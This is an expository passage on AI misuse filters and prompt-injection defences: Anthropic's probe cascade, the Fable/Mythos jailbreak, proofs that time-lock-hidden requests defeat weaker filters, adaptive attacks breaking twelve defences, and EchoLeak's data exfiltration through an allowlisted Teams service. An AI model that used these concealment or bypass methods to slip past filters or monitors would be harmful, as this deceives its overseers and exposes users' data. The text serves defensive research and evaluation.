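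To compare the designs, they again paid people to attack them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. These numbers are too small to prove much, since two equally vulnerable designs would still produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. Other evidence also favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

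### Making the filter cheap

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model had to check every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage cascade, the same arrangement as in Claude Code's auto mode. A small classifier checked all traffic and passed roughly 10% to a larger one. The small classifier was about a third of the larger one's size and used about a third of the compute. If checking everything with the larger classifier took 1 unit of compute, the cascade would take about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it in the first stage. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

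Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the cascade, but experts outside the programme found some. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. This is a good reason to treat a bounty that yields no universal jailbreak as a measure of how hard its participants tried under the incentives they had.

Since most of the cascade's cost was in the first stage, the researchers replaced it with something that costs almost nothing. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

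p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are weights fixed by training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The guarded model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

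The training labels again apply to whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that opening, although there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted the penalty at each position by how strongly the averaged score z_t pointed to harm:

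w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all positions s

Suppose three positions in a harmful answer have averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so the low scores at the opening add almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless answer, the same weighting makes the penalty for a single confident false alarm very large. That is appropriate because, in use, one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

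The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe and the classifier worked much better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. This partly answers the worry that a trick which fools a model may also fool its guard. A plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that an attacker can hide a request from an outside classifier, but the guarded model has to understand the request to answer it, and the probe works from that model's own processing.

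The final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's 55% and the classifier's 45%. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
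|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of about 40-fold relative to their own exchange classifier, but the reduction is closer to 29-fold relative to the older design. If the older design added roughly the 23.7% measured in 2025, the new system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

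The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, was measured over a month of real traffic in December 2025. The researchers compare it with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of the improvement. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the plain cascade.

Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could easily be luck. The two designs also guarded different Claude models in their tests, and the researchers changed the questions and payments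 partway through the series. It seems safe to conclude that the new system is at least not much weaker than the old one, while using a small fraction of the compute.

### One model under two names

By mid-2026, what Anthropic could sell to the public depended on its filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos class of models, because it considered them so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, in June, it released a public version.

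It did so by offering the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to approved organisations with some of the safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that could block a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* relays Anthropic's statements that the filters would do this in under 5% of sessions and that testing had found no universal jailbreaks. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep all their traffic for 30 days.

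Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It attributes Fable 5's lack of such unique offensive abilities to the safeguards. A user who got past them would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique got past the classifiers and led the US government to impose export controls. By 1 July, about three weeks after a launch that had followed apparently clean tests, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both back. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure applies only to an attack Anthropic already knew about.

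Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because people who fix software flaws have to find them first, so their questions look much like an attacker's. In biology, Anthropic has since loosened its filters. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology that serve both medicine and weapons.

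Classifying text more accurately cannot fully solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same question, and the right response depends on which of them is asking. Vetting addresses this directly by granting access based on the user's identity instead of the text. But a vetted person can turn out to be malicious or lose control of an account, and vetting shuts out honest researchers who haven't applied or don't qualify.

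Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next versions, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He wrote that the company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that some launches had slipped as a result. His statement included no end date for the pause and no figure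 for how good the classifiers would have to be. In the same essay he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the training of the next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the training delay.

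## The proof that some prompt filters cannot work

Bounty programmes cannot show whether a better filter would stop every attacker. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter that does far less computation than the model can pick out the harmful prompts. The proof relies on a widely trusted assumption from cryptography.

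Most filters use far less computation than the models they protect, because they have to be fast and cheap to run. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball et al., ICLR 2026 version) gives the example of Llama Guard, Meta's filter model. The largest Llama Guard model has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models.

### The setting

The proof concerns a model M that uses about t steps of computation on each token, and a filter F that reads each prompt and passes or rejects it. F's builders can test prompts on M beforehand, but F cannot look inside M when it runs.

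A program G stands in for honest users and writes harmless prompts. F has to pass nearly all of these, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. The attacker has another program, G′, which takes a harmful request m and writes a prompt that conceals it. The two kinds of prompt are indistinguishable to F if

|P(F rejects a prompt from G′) − P(F rejects a prompt from G)| ≤ δ

for some very small δ. Suppose F rejects 0.05% of harmless prompts. If δ is 0.01%, F rejects at most 0.06% of the attacker's prompts.

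The theorem states that for any M, and any G whose prompts are varied enough, there exist a G′ and an altered model M′ such that:

- M′ answers a prompt that conceals m as M would have answered m itself.
- M′ almost always answers a prompt from G as M would.
- No filter that runs in much less than t^ε steps can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that comes from the cryptographic assumption. If ε were 1/2 and t were a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps.

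### Time-lock puzzles

The proof needs a message that M′ can read and F cannot, even though F knows everything about the method. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner published a suitable tool in 1996, the time-lock puzzle, which anyone can make quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The solver has to compute

x^(2^T) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret primes, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The only known method is to square x, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, T times.

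With N = 7 × 11 = 77, x = 2 and T = 10, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two primes. They divide the full exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications even if T is in the billions.

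Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand processors are no faster than one. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, but decades of cryptographic work support that assumption. A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Cryptographers have designed other puzzles that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to those.

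### Hiding a request in an ordinary prompt

The attacker can use the solution of a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful request. A prompt full of random-looking digits would be suspicious, though, so the proof hides the digits in the wording of an ordinary prompt. A language model writes by choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, and a computer makes those choices by consuming a string of random bits. G′ supplies its own bits instead:

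1. G′ makes a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request with the solution.
2. It scrambles the puzzle and the encrypted request so that they look like random bits.
3. It runs G with these bits in place of the random ones. The result reads like any other prompt from G.
4. M′ works backwards from the wording of the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle by T squarings, decrypts the request and answers it.
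5. If the decryption doesn't produce a request from a list of harmful ones, M′ answers the prompt as written.

Recovering the bits is hard because a single token may not determine them. If G chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, it needs two random bits, and three of the four possible pairs lead to the likelier token. Someone who sees that token can't tell which pair G used. Ball and colleagues therefore carry the leftover randomness (log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits) into the choice of the next token, so that the whole prompt eventually determines every bit.

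The attacker sets T so that M′ can complete the squarings and F cannot. If F could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it could distinguish a locked puzzle from random bits without solving the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption about time-lock puzzles.

The construction needs a long prompt and can hide only a very short request. The numbers N and x alone take up thousands of bits, so the prompt has to contain thousands of bits' worth of free choices, which is more than a one-line question allows. The length of the hidden request grows only with the logarithm of the key length, so the request works rather like an entry number in the list of harmful requests that M′ already holds.

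Ball and colleagues stress that any user can trigger M′ without sharing a secret with it. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model publishes a key for attackers to use, the attack works without a puzzle. The result then covers every filter with a feasible running time, including filters more powerful than the model.

### Filtering the answers

A second theorem concerns output filters, which see both the prompt and the answer. It applies even to filters that can do more computation than the model. For any model M whose answers are varied enough, there exist an altered model M′ and a measure of harm such that the answers of M′ are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the answers of M.

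In the construction, M′ hides harmful content in the wording of a harmless-looking answer and locks it with the same puzzle, which takes longer to solve than the filter can run. The measure of harm represents what eventually happens in the world, so it allows enough time for the lock to be opened. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure.

The proof assumes that recognising harm takes more computation than the filter has available. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. A nerve agent recipe in plain English is much easier to recognise, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the output classifiers of the previous section to miss one. The theorem would matter if a model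 locked the recipe inside an innocent answer, because a user could run a computer for a week to unlock it, while the filter might have only a second to check the answer.

### Undecidable meaning and assembled answers

Two years earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had argued in *LLM Censorship* that filters which judge meaning face limits no matter how much computing power they have. Part of their case uses Rice's theorem, which also underlies the argument that containment is incomputable. The theorem implies that no filter can correctly judge the behaviour of every program a model might read or write. They concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length.

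Their other impossibility argument does apply to short texts. A user can ask for an answer in a code that only the user can reverse. The coded text carries the same information, so they require a filter that forbids the original to forbid the coded version too. But for any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, and the user might know that code, so the filter must forbid the permitted text as well. The filter must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

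The proof is valid, but it depends on a very demanding standard that forbids a text if anyone might have agreed on a secret meaning for it. It also assumes that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result doesn't hold for a filter that also reads the prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

The paper also describes an attack that doesn't need a code. A user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, requests each in a separate conversation and puts the answers together. The paper's example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Each function in such a program may also have legitimate uses, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives all the parts together.

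In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for a forbidden text bit by bit. The 3,000-character page from the discussion of oracles would take 24,000 conversations. An input filter might well flag the strange requests, and an operator might notice the traffic.

The more realistic version requires the attacker to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't already know what to spell learns nothing from a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet. The attack therefore suits a competent programmer better than the untrained weapon-maker that Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to stop. Tools make the problem worse, because outputs that each look harmless can combine to cause harm when software acts on them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend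 treating it as a computer security problem and controlling which data and tools an untrusted input can affect.

### The Defense Trilemma

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt rather than rejecting it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on these, and a computer proof checker verified it. They picture all possible prompts as points in a connected space, meaning one that doesn't fall into separate pieces. A function f scores how badly the model behaves on each prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The defence D replaces each prompt x with D(x). They prove that D cannot have all of these properties:

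- Continuity: similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- Preserved usefulness: D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt x.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x, and let τ = 0.5. D must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because D is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But f(0.5) is not below the threshold, so D is not complete.

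This failure occurs exactly at the threshold, where the model's behaviour may be harmless. A stronger version of the proof shows that prompts scoring well above the threshold can also stay unsafe if the score rises steeply enough. Suppose the score rises by 5 for each unit of distance from the boundary, while the defence can lower it by at most 2 per unit. A prompt 0.1 units past the boundary scores τ + 0.5, and the defence can lower that only to τ + 0.3.

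The proof's weak assumption is that the defence is continuous. On the line above, a defence that sends every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 preserves all the safe prompts and makes everything safe. It jumps at 0.5, just as an ordinary filter jumps when it passes one prompt and refuses a slightly worse one. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample themselves, and they exclude filters that reject prompts, filters on outputs and human review from their result. But their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study.

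The paper's own data show how much continuity matters. It maps the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 82 points, of which 66 were unsafe. In a calculation on this map, a defence that could jump up to eight grid steps left no unsafe points. That defence isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A smooth defence that mostly moved prompts sideways left 68 points unsafe, including all three that the theorem had predicted. Several of the other checks used a defence that changed nothing, so they had little chance of failing.

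Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets. If a defence preserves safe prompts and makes everything safe, it must send at least two different prompts to the same result. This is a minor limitation, since a filter that gives every dangerous request the same refusal already does this.

### How far the main theorem reaches

Ball and colleagues' theorem covers filters that reject prompts, and it has attracted the broadest claims. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

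The theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks, as Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course. M′ is a new model that someone has deliberately built around M to be open to them. An honestly trained chat model has no known tendency to extract random bits from a user's phrasing and repeatedly square them.

Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator, has to work on every model, because the regulator can't see inside them. One bad model would defeat the guarantee. They conclude that government auditors should have access to models' weights. This argument is good when the auditor doesn't trust the developer. It is weaker when a company filters a model it trained itself, though even the company can't fully inspect what training has produced.

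They also argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. People had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. There is some evidence that the same has happened with filters. Quanta Magazine describes a later attack, inspired by the theorem, that disguised requests so that several commercial models could decode them but the filters could not. However, Ball and colleagues describe the same attack as defeating safeguards inside the models, so it isn't a clean test of separate filters. The attack also used a simple disguise and no real cryptography.

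The main theorem applies only when the model does far more computation than the filter, with a gap between t and t^ε. A filter that always uses a quarter of the model's computation falls outside it. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability is therefore stronger than what they prove. A filter can also read the model's internals, as the probe in Anthropic's newest system does. The decrypted request exists somewhere in the computation of M′, but the theorem doesn't address whether a probe would find it.

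Refusing any input the filter can't parse would stop crude encodings but not this construction, because its prompts are ordinary prose. Restricting users to a short list of prompts could work, because the wording would have no room for a puzzle. A filter could also paraphrase each prompt to scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues have a further theorem about such rewriting, but it assumes a hidden mark that survives the edits, and its formal version also assumes that the attacker and the model share a secret key.

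### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues draw the philosophical conclusion from their results that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They picture a powerful AI as a brain in a vat, with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs, and argue that no such arrangement can make the AI safe. If a filter is weaker than the AI, the theorems apply. If it is equally capable, they ask why anyone would still use the untrusted AI. Gluch and colleagues add that an equally powerful filter would itself need to be made safe.

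They direct this argument against a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals and use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Ball and colleagues argue that this guardrail couldn't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. In the conference version, they changed the paper's title, dropped the sentence about judgment from the abstract and moved this discussion to an appendix.

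The philosophical conclusion is open to several objections. The filter in the main theorem fails because it doesn't have enough time to do the arithmetic, which is not obviously a failure of judgment. The theorem also does not rule out that a separate filter with enough time could succeed. A powerful model could also be worth using as a filter even if nobody would trust it to do the work itself. A filter that can only pass or reject conveys one bit per prompt, so it has far less opportunity to do harm than a model that writes long answers or runs commands. Running it might double the cost, which some operators would accept for dangerous subjects.

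Ball and colleagues also claim that the only way to ultimately judge how harmful an output is is to execute it in the world. For an agent's actions, a sandbox offers a partial alternative. An operator can run a program there and watch what it does while its reach is limited, although some harms will appear only outside. None of these proofs weakens limits on what a model can do. If M′ decrypts a hidden instruction to send a user's files to a stranger, egress control that denies the stranger's address will still block the transfer, even if no one detects the instruction.

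## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who adapt

Ball and colleagues' proof doesn't show how well filters protect ordinary models. Researchers usually test this by running a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

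The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Its authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and one of the defences they broke was a Google product.

### The defences and the attackers

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to resist jailbreaks. Another three train the model itself. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach it to ignore instructions that arrive as data, and Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks.

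Four of the twelve defences are filters. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published how the fourth, Model Armor, works.

The last two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it.

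All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and trying again. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of it:

- Gradient attacks calculate how changing each token would affect the model's output. They need access to the model's internals, and the researchers used them only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that work. For each target it ran 32 sessions of five attempts.
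- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario.
- People attacked the defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works for a user in simulated email, travel and messaging systems that contain text planted to divert it. Software then checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. The researchers chose 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For jailbreaks they used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and they tested StruQ and Data Sentinel on two simpler sets of instructions.

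### What the attacks achieved

The table shows AgentDojo results for the search attack. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model. The fixed attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues reran it, so these rates can differ from the ones first published. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2%.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
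|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The other defences did no better. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning got past Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker could redirect the model about as well as it could with no defence.

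Human competitors and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The filters did make attacks harder. Without a defence, the median successful search took 13 tries, compared with 46 against PIGuard. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, which was harder to fool, PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 49% and Model Armor reduced it to 56%, but PromptGuard didn't reduce it. A filter also gives the operator a record of the attempts it blocks, so an operator may notice an attacker who needs dozens of tries, though Nasr and colleagues didn't test this. They concluded that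 filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks but that stacking several of them doesn't solve the problem.

PIGuard and Protect AI, the two filters that slowed the search most, also interfered most with ordinary work. With either in place, the agent completed 39% of its users' tasks instead of 74%. Some of their apparent strength may therefore come from blocking too much, and it isn't clear how much would remain if their developers tuned them to a tolerable false positive rate.

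### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Let s(x) be 1 if attack x succeeds and 0 if it fails. A fixed test of n attacks reports the average,

(s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

where somebody wrote all n attacks before the defence existed. An attacker with a budget of B tries wants only one success, so what matters is

max(s(x₁), s(x₂), …, s(x_B))

and the attacker chooses each new x after seeing what happened to the earlier ones. A filter that blocks 99 of 100 known attacks scores 99% on the fixed test, but an attacker who discovers the remaining one can keep using it.

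The competition results show how much the two measures can differ. In one MELON challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 0.4% of submitted attacks succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defence. At a 0.4% success rate, 500 independent attempts would still have about an 87% chance of at least one success.

Fixed tests have another problem when developers have trained the defence on similar attacks. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the benchmark's attacks rather than what makes them attacks. Many of the successful injections in the study looked like routine office notes, and a filter couldn't have flagged them without also flagging many real office notes.

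Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, which can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. A defence can therefore fail even after its designers report an adaptive test, because they may not try very hard to break their own work.

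A fair test lets the attacker know how the defence works. With MELON guarding an agent based on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. The test should also use several kinds of attacker, including people, and give them a realistic budget, stated in the report. It should measure what the attack did rather than rely on another model's rating, since attacks can fool the models that grade them too. In the StruQ tests, one automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. The report should also include results without the defence and the share of harmless work the defence prevents. As Anderson warned in 1972, passing such a test doesn't prove a defence is secure.

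### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Security's own account.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and follow the email's instructions. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why security researchers call the attack "zero-click".

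The attack had to get past several protections. Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections, but the email was written as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Microsoft also removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in an alternative format. The stolen data could then leave in an image request that the browser sent automatically.

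The final barrier was an allowlist of addresses from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch content from other addresses on request. The data went out through that service, much as documents later left Claude Cowork through Anthropic's servers. EchoLeak was therefore a failure of containment as well as filtering, since a tighter allowlist would have stopped the automatic leak even though the classifier had missed the email.

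Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Copilot now strips embedded images and the troublesome kind of link from incoming outside content, and that the patches reportedly let organisations keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Neither change requires Copilot to recognise an email as malicious, though the second may cause it to miss relevant information. Soon afterwards, Microsoft (2025) described a layered defence that still includes a classifier but also uses fixed rules to block known methods of data theft, though these rules cannot cover methods that nobody has discovered yet.

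### Whether broken filters are useless

The results of Nasr and colleagues don't show that filters are useless. The search attack received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial product would normally hide. Three of the four filters were also small and needed little compute. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which need much more, withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break them, although some people eventually succeeded.

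Attackers who get less feedback succeed less often, but still far more often than a fixed test suggests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) limited an automated attacker to six rounds of revision. Its only feedback was how often each injection worked, and it wasn't told which defence it faced. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% under the fixed attack to 28%, and the rate against Protect AI rose from 7.2% to 15.4%.

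The same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. PIGuard prevented nearly half of these successful attacks and Protect AI about 70%, which is a real benefit. But agents again became much less useful, as each filter reduced the number of harmless tasks they completed by between a quarter and a half.

The benefit also depended on how precisely the user had described the task. With PIGuard in place, 17.3% of attacks succeeded when the user had specified everything, such as a new address to save, and 54.2% succeeded when the user asked the agent to do whatever a to-do list said. An injection in a to-do list can pass as one more item without being worded like an attack. People use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out, so the higher figure may be closer to real use.

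Limiting the number of attempts makes a considerable difference. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) found that automated attackers succeeded in 0–1% of cases on their first try and in 8.3–19.0% when they had 15 rounds to adapt. The defending models treated each round as a new conversation, so they couldn't detect repeated attempts.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers didn't run out of ideas, and limiting attempts would have reduced successes by about the same factor. At 0.5%, an attacker needs around 200 attempts per success. Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks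 of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation they were inserting text into.

Whether a company can enforce such a limit depends on where the attacker practises. Someone attempting a jailbreak has to use an account, which the provider can slow down or ban. Someone planning a prompt injection can practise on their own account, where the provider may also catch them, and then send the attack to thousands of strangers. Practising on a freely downloadable model avoids the provider, but the attack may then not work on the provider's model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. Attacking GPT-5 directly worked about 5% of the time, and at least one of four independent attempts succeeded in 30% of scenarios.

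Attackers are improving too. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that recent Gemini models resist more than 99% of the attacks that people wrote for an earlier public competition. They then had 16 AI agents work together on new attacks, sharing notes and copying from a leaderboard. The attacking agents tried to make a target agent use a tool unrelated to its task, such as a blood pressure log when the task was to book a tutoring session. These actions were mostly harmless, so the test measured whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognises danger.

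A security test can go out of date simply because a better attacking model comes out. When Google's weaker Flash models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, they failed in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, the attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full budget of 320.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external filters for those tests, so the results don't show what the filters would have added. In a smaller experiment they left the filters on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their attacker succeeded in six of them within 25 tries.

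Developers can also use adaptive attackers to strengthen a model. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker by having it compete against the models it attacked, then used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant. That improves the model's own behaviour, so a separate filter would have fewer attacks to catch.

One kind of filter has held up against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets in a model's prompt. Every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that survived used ordinary application code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Its task was much easier than PIGuard's, because software can look for a known secret without judging the intent behind a stranger's email. Glukhov and colleagues' argument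 suggests that a model might still reveal a secret by encoding it in a way the software doesn't recognise.

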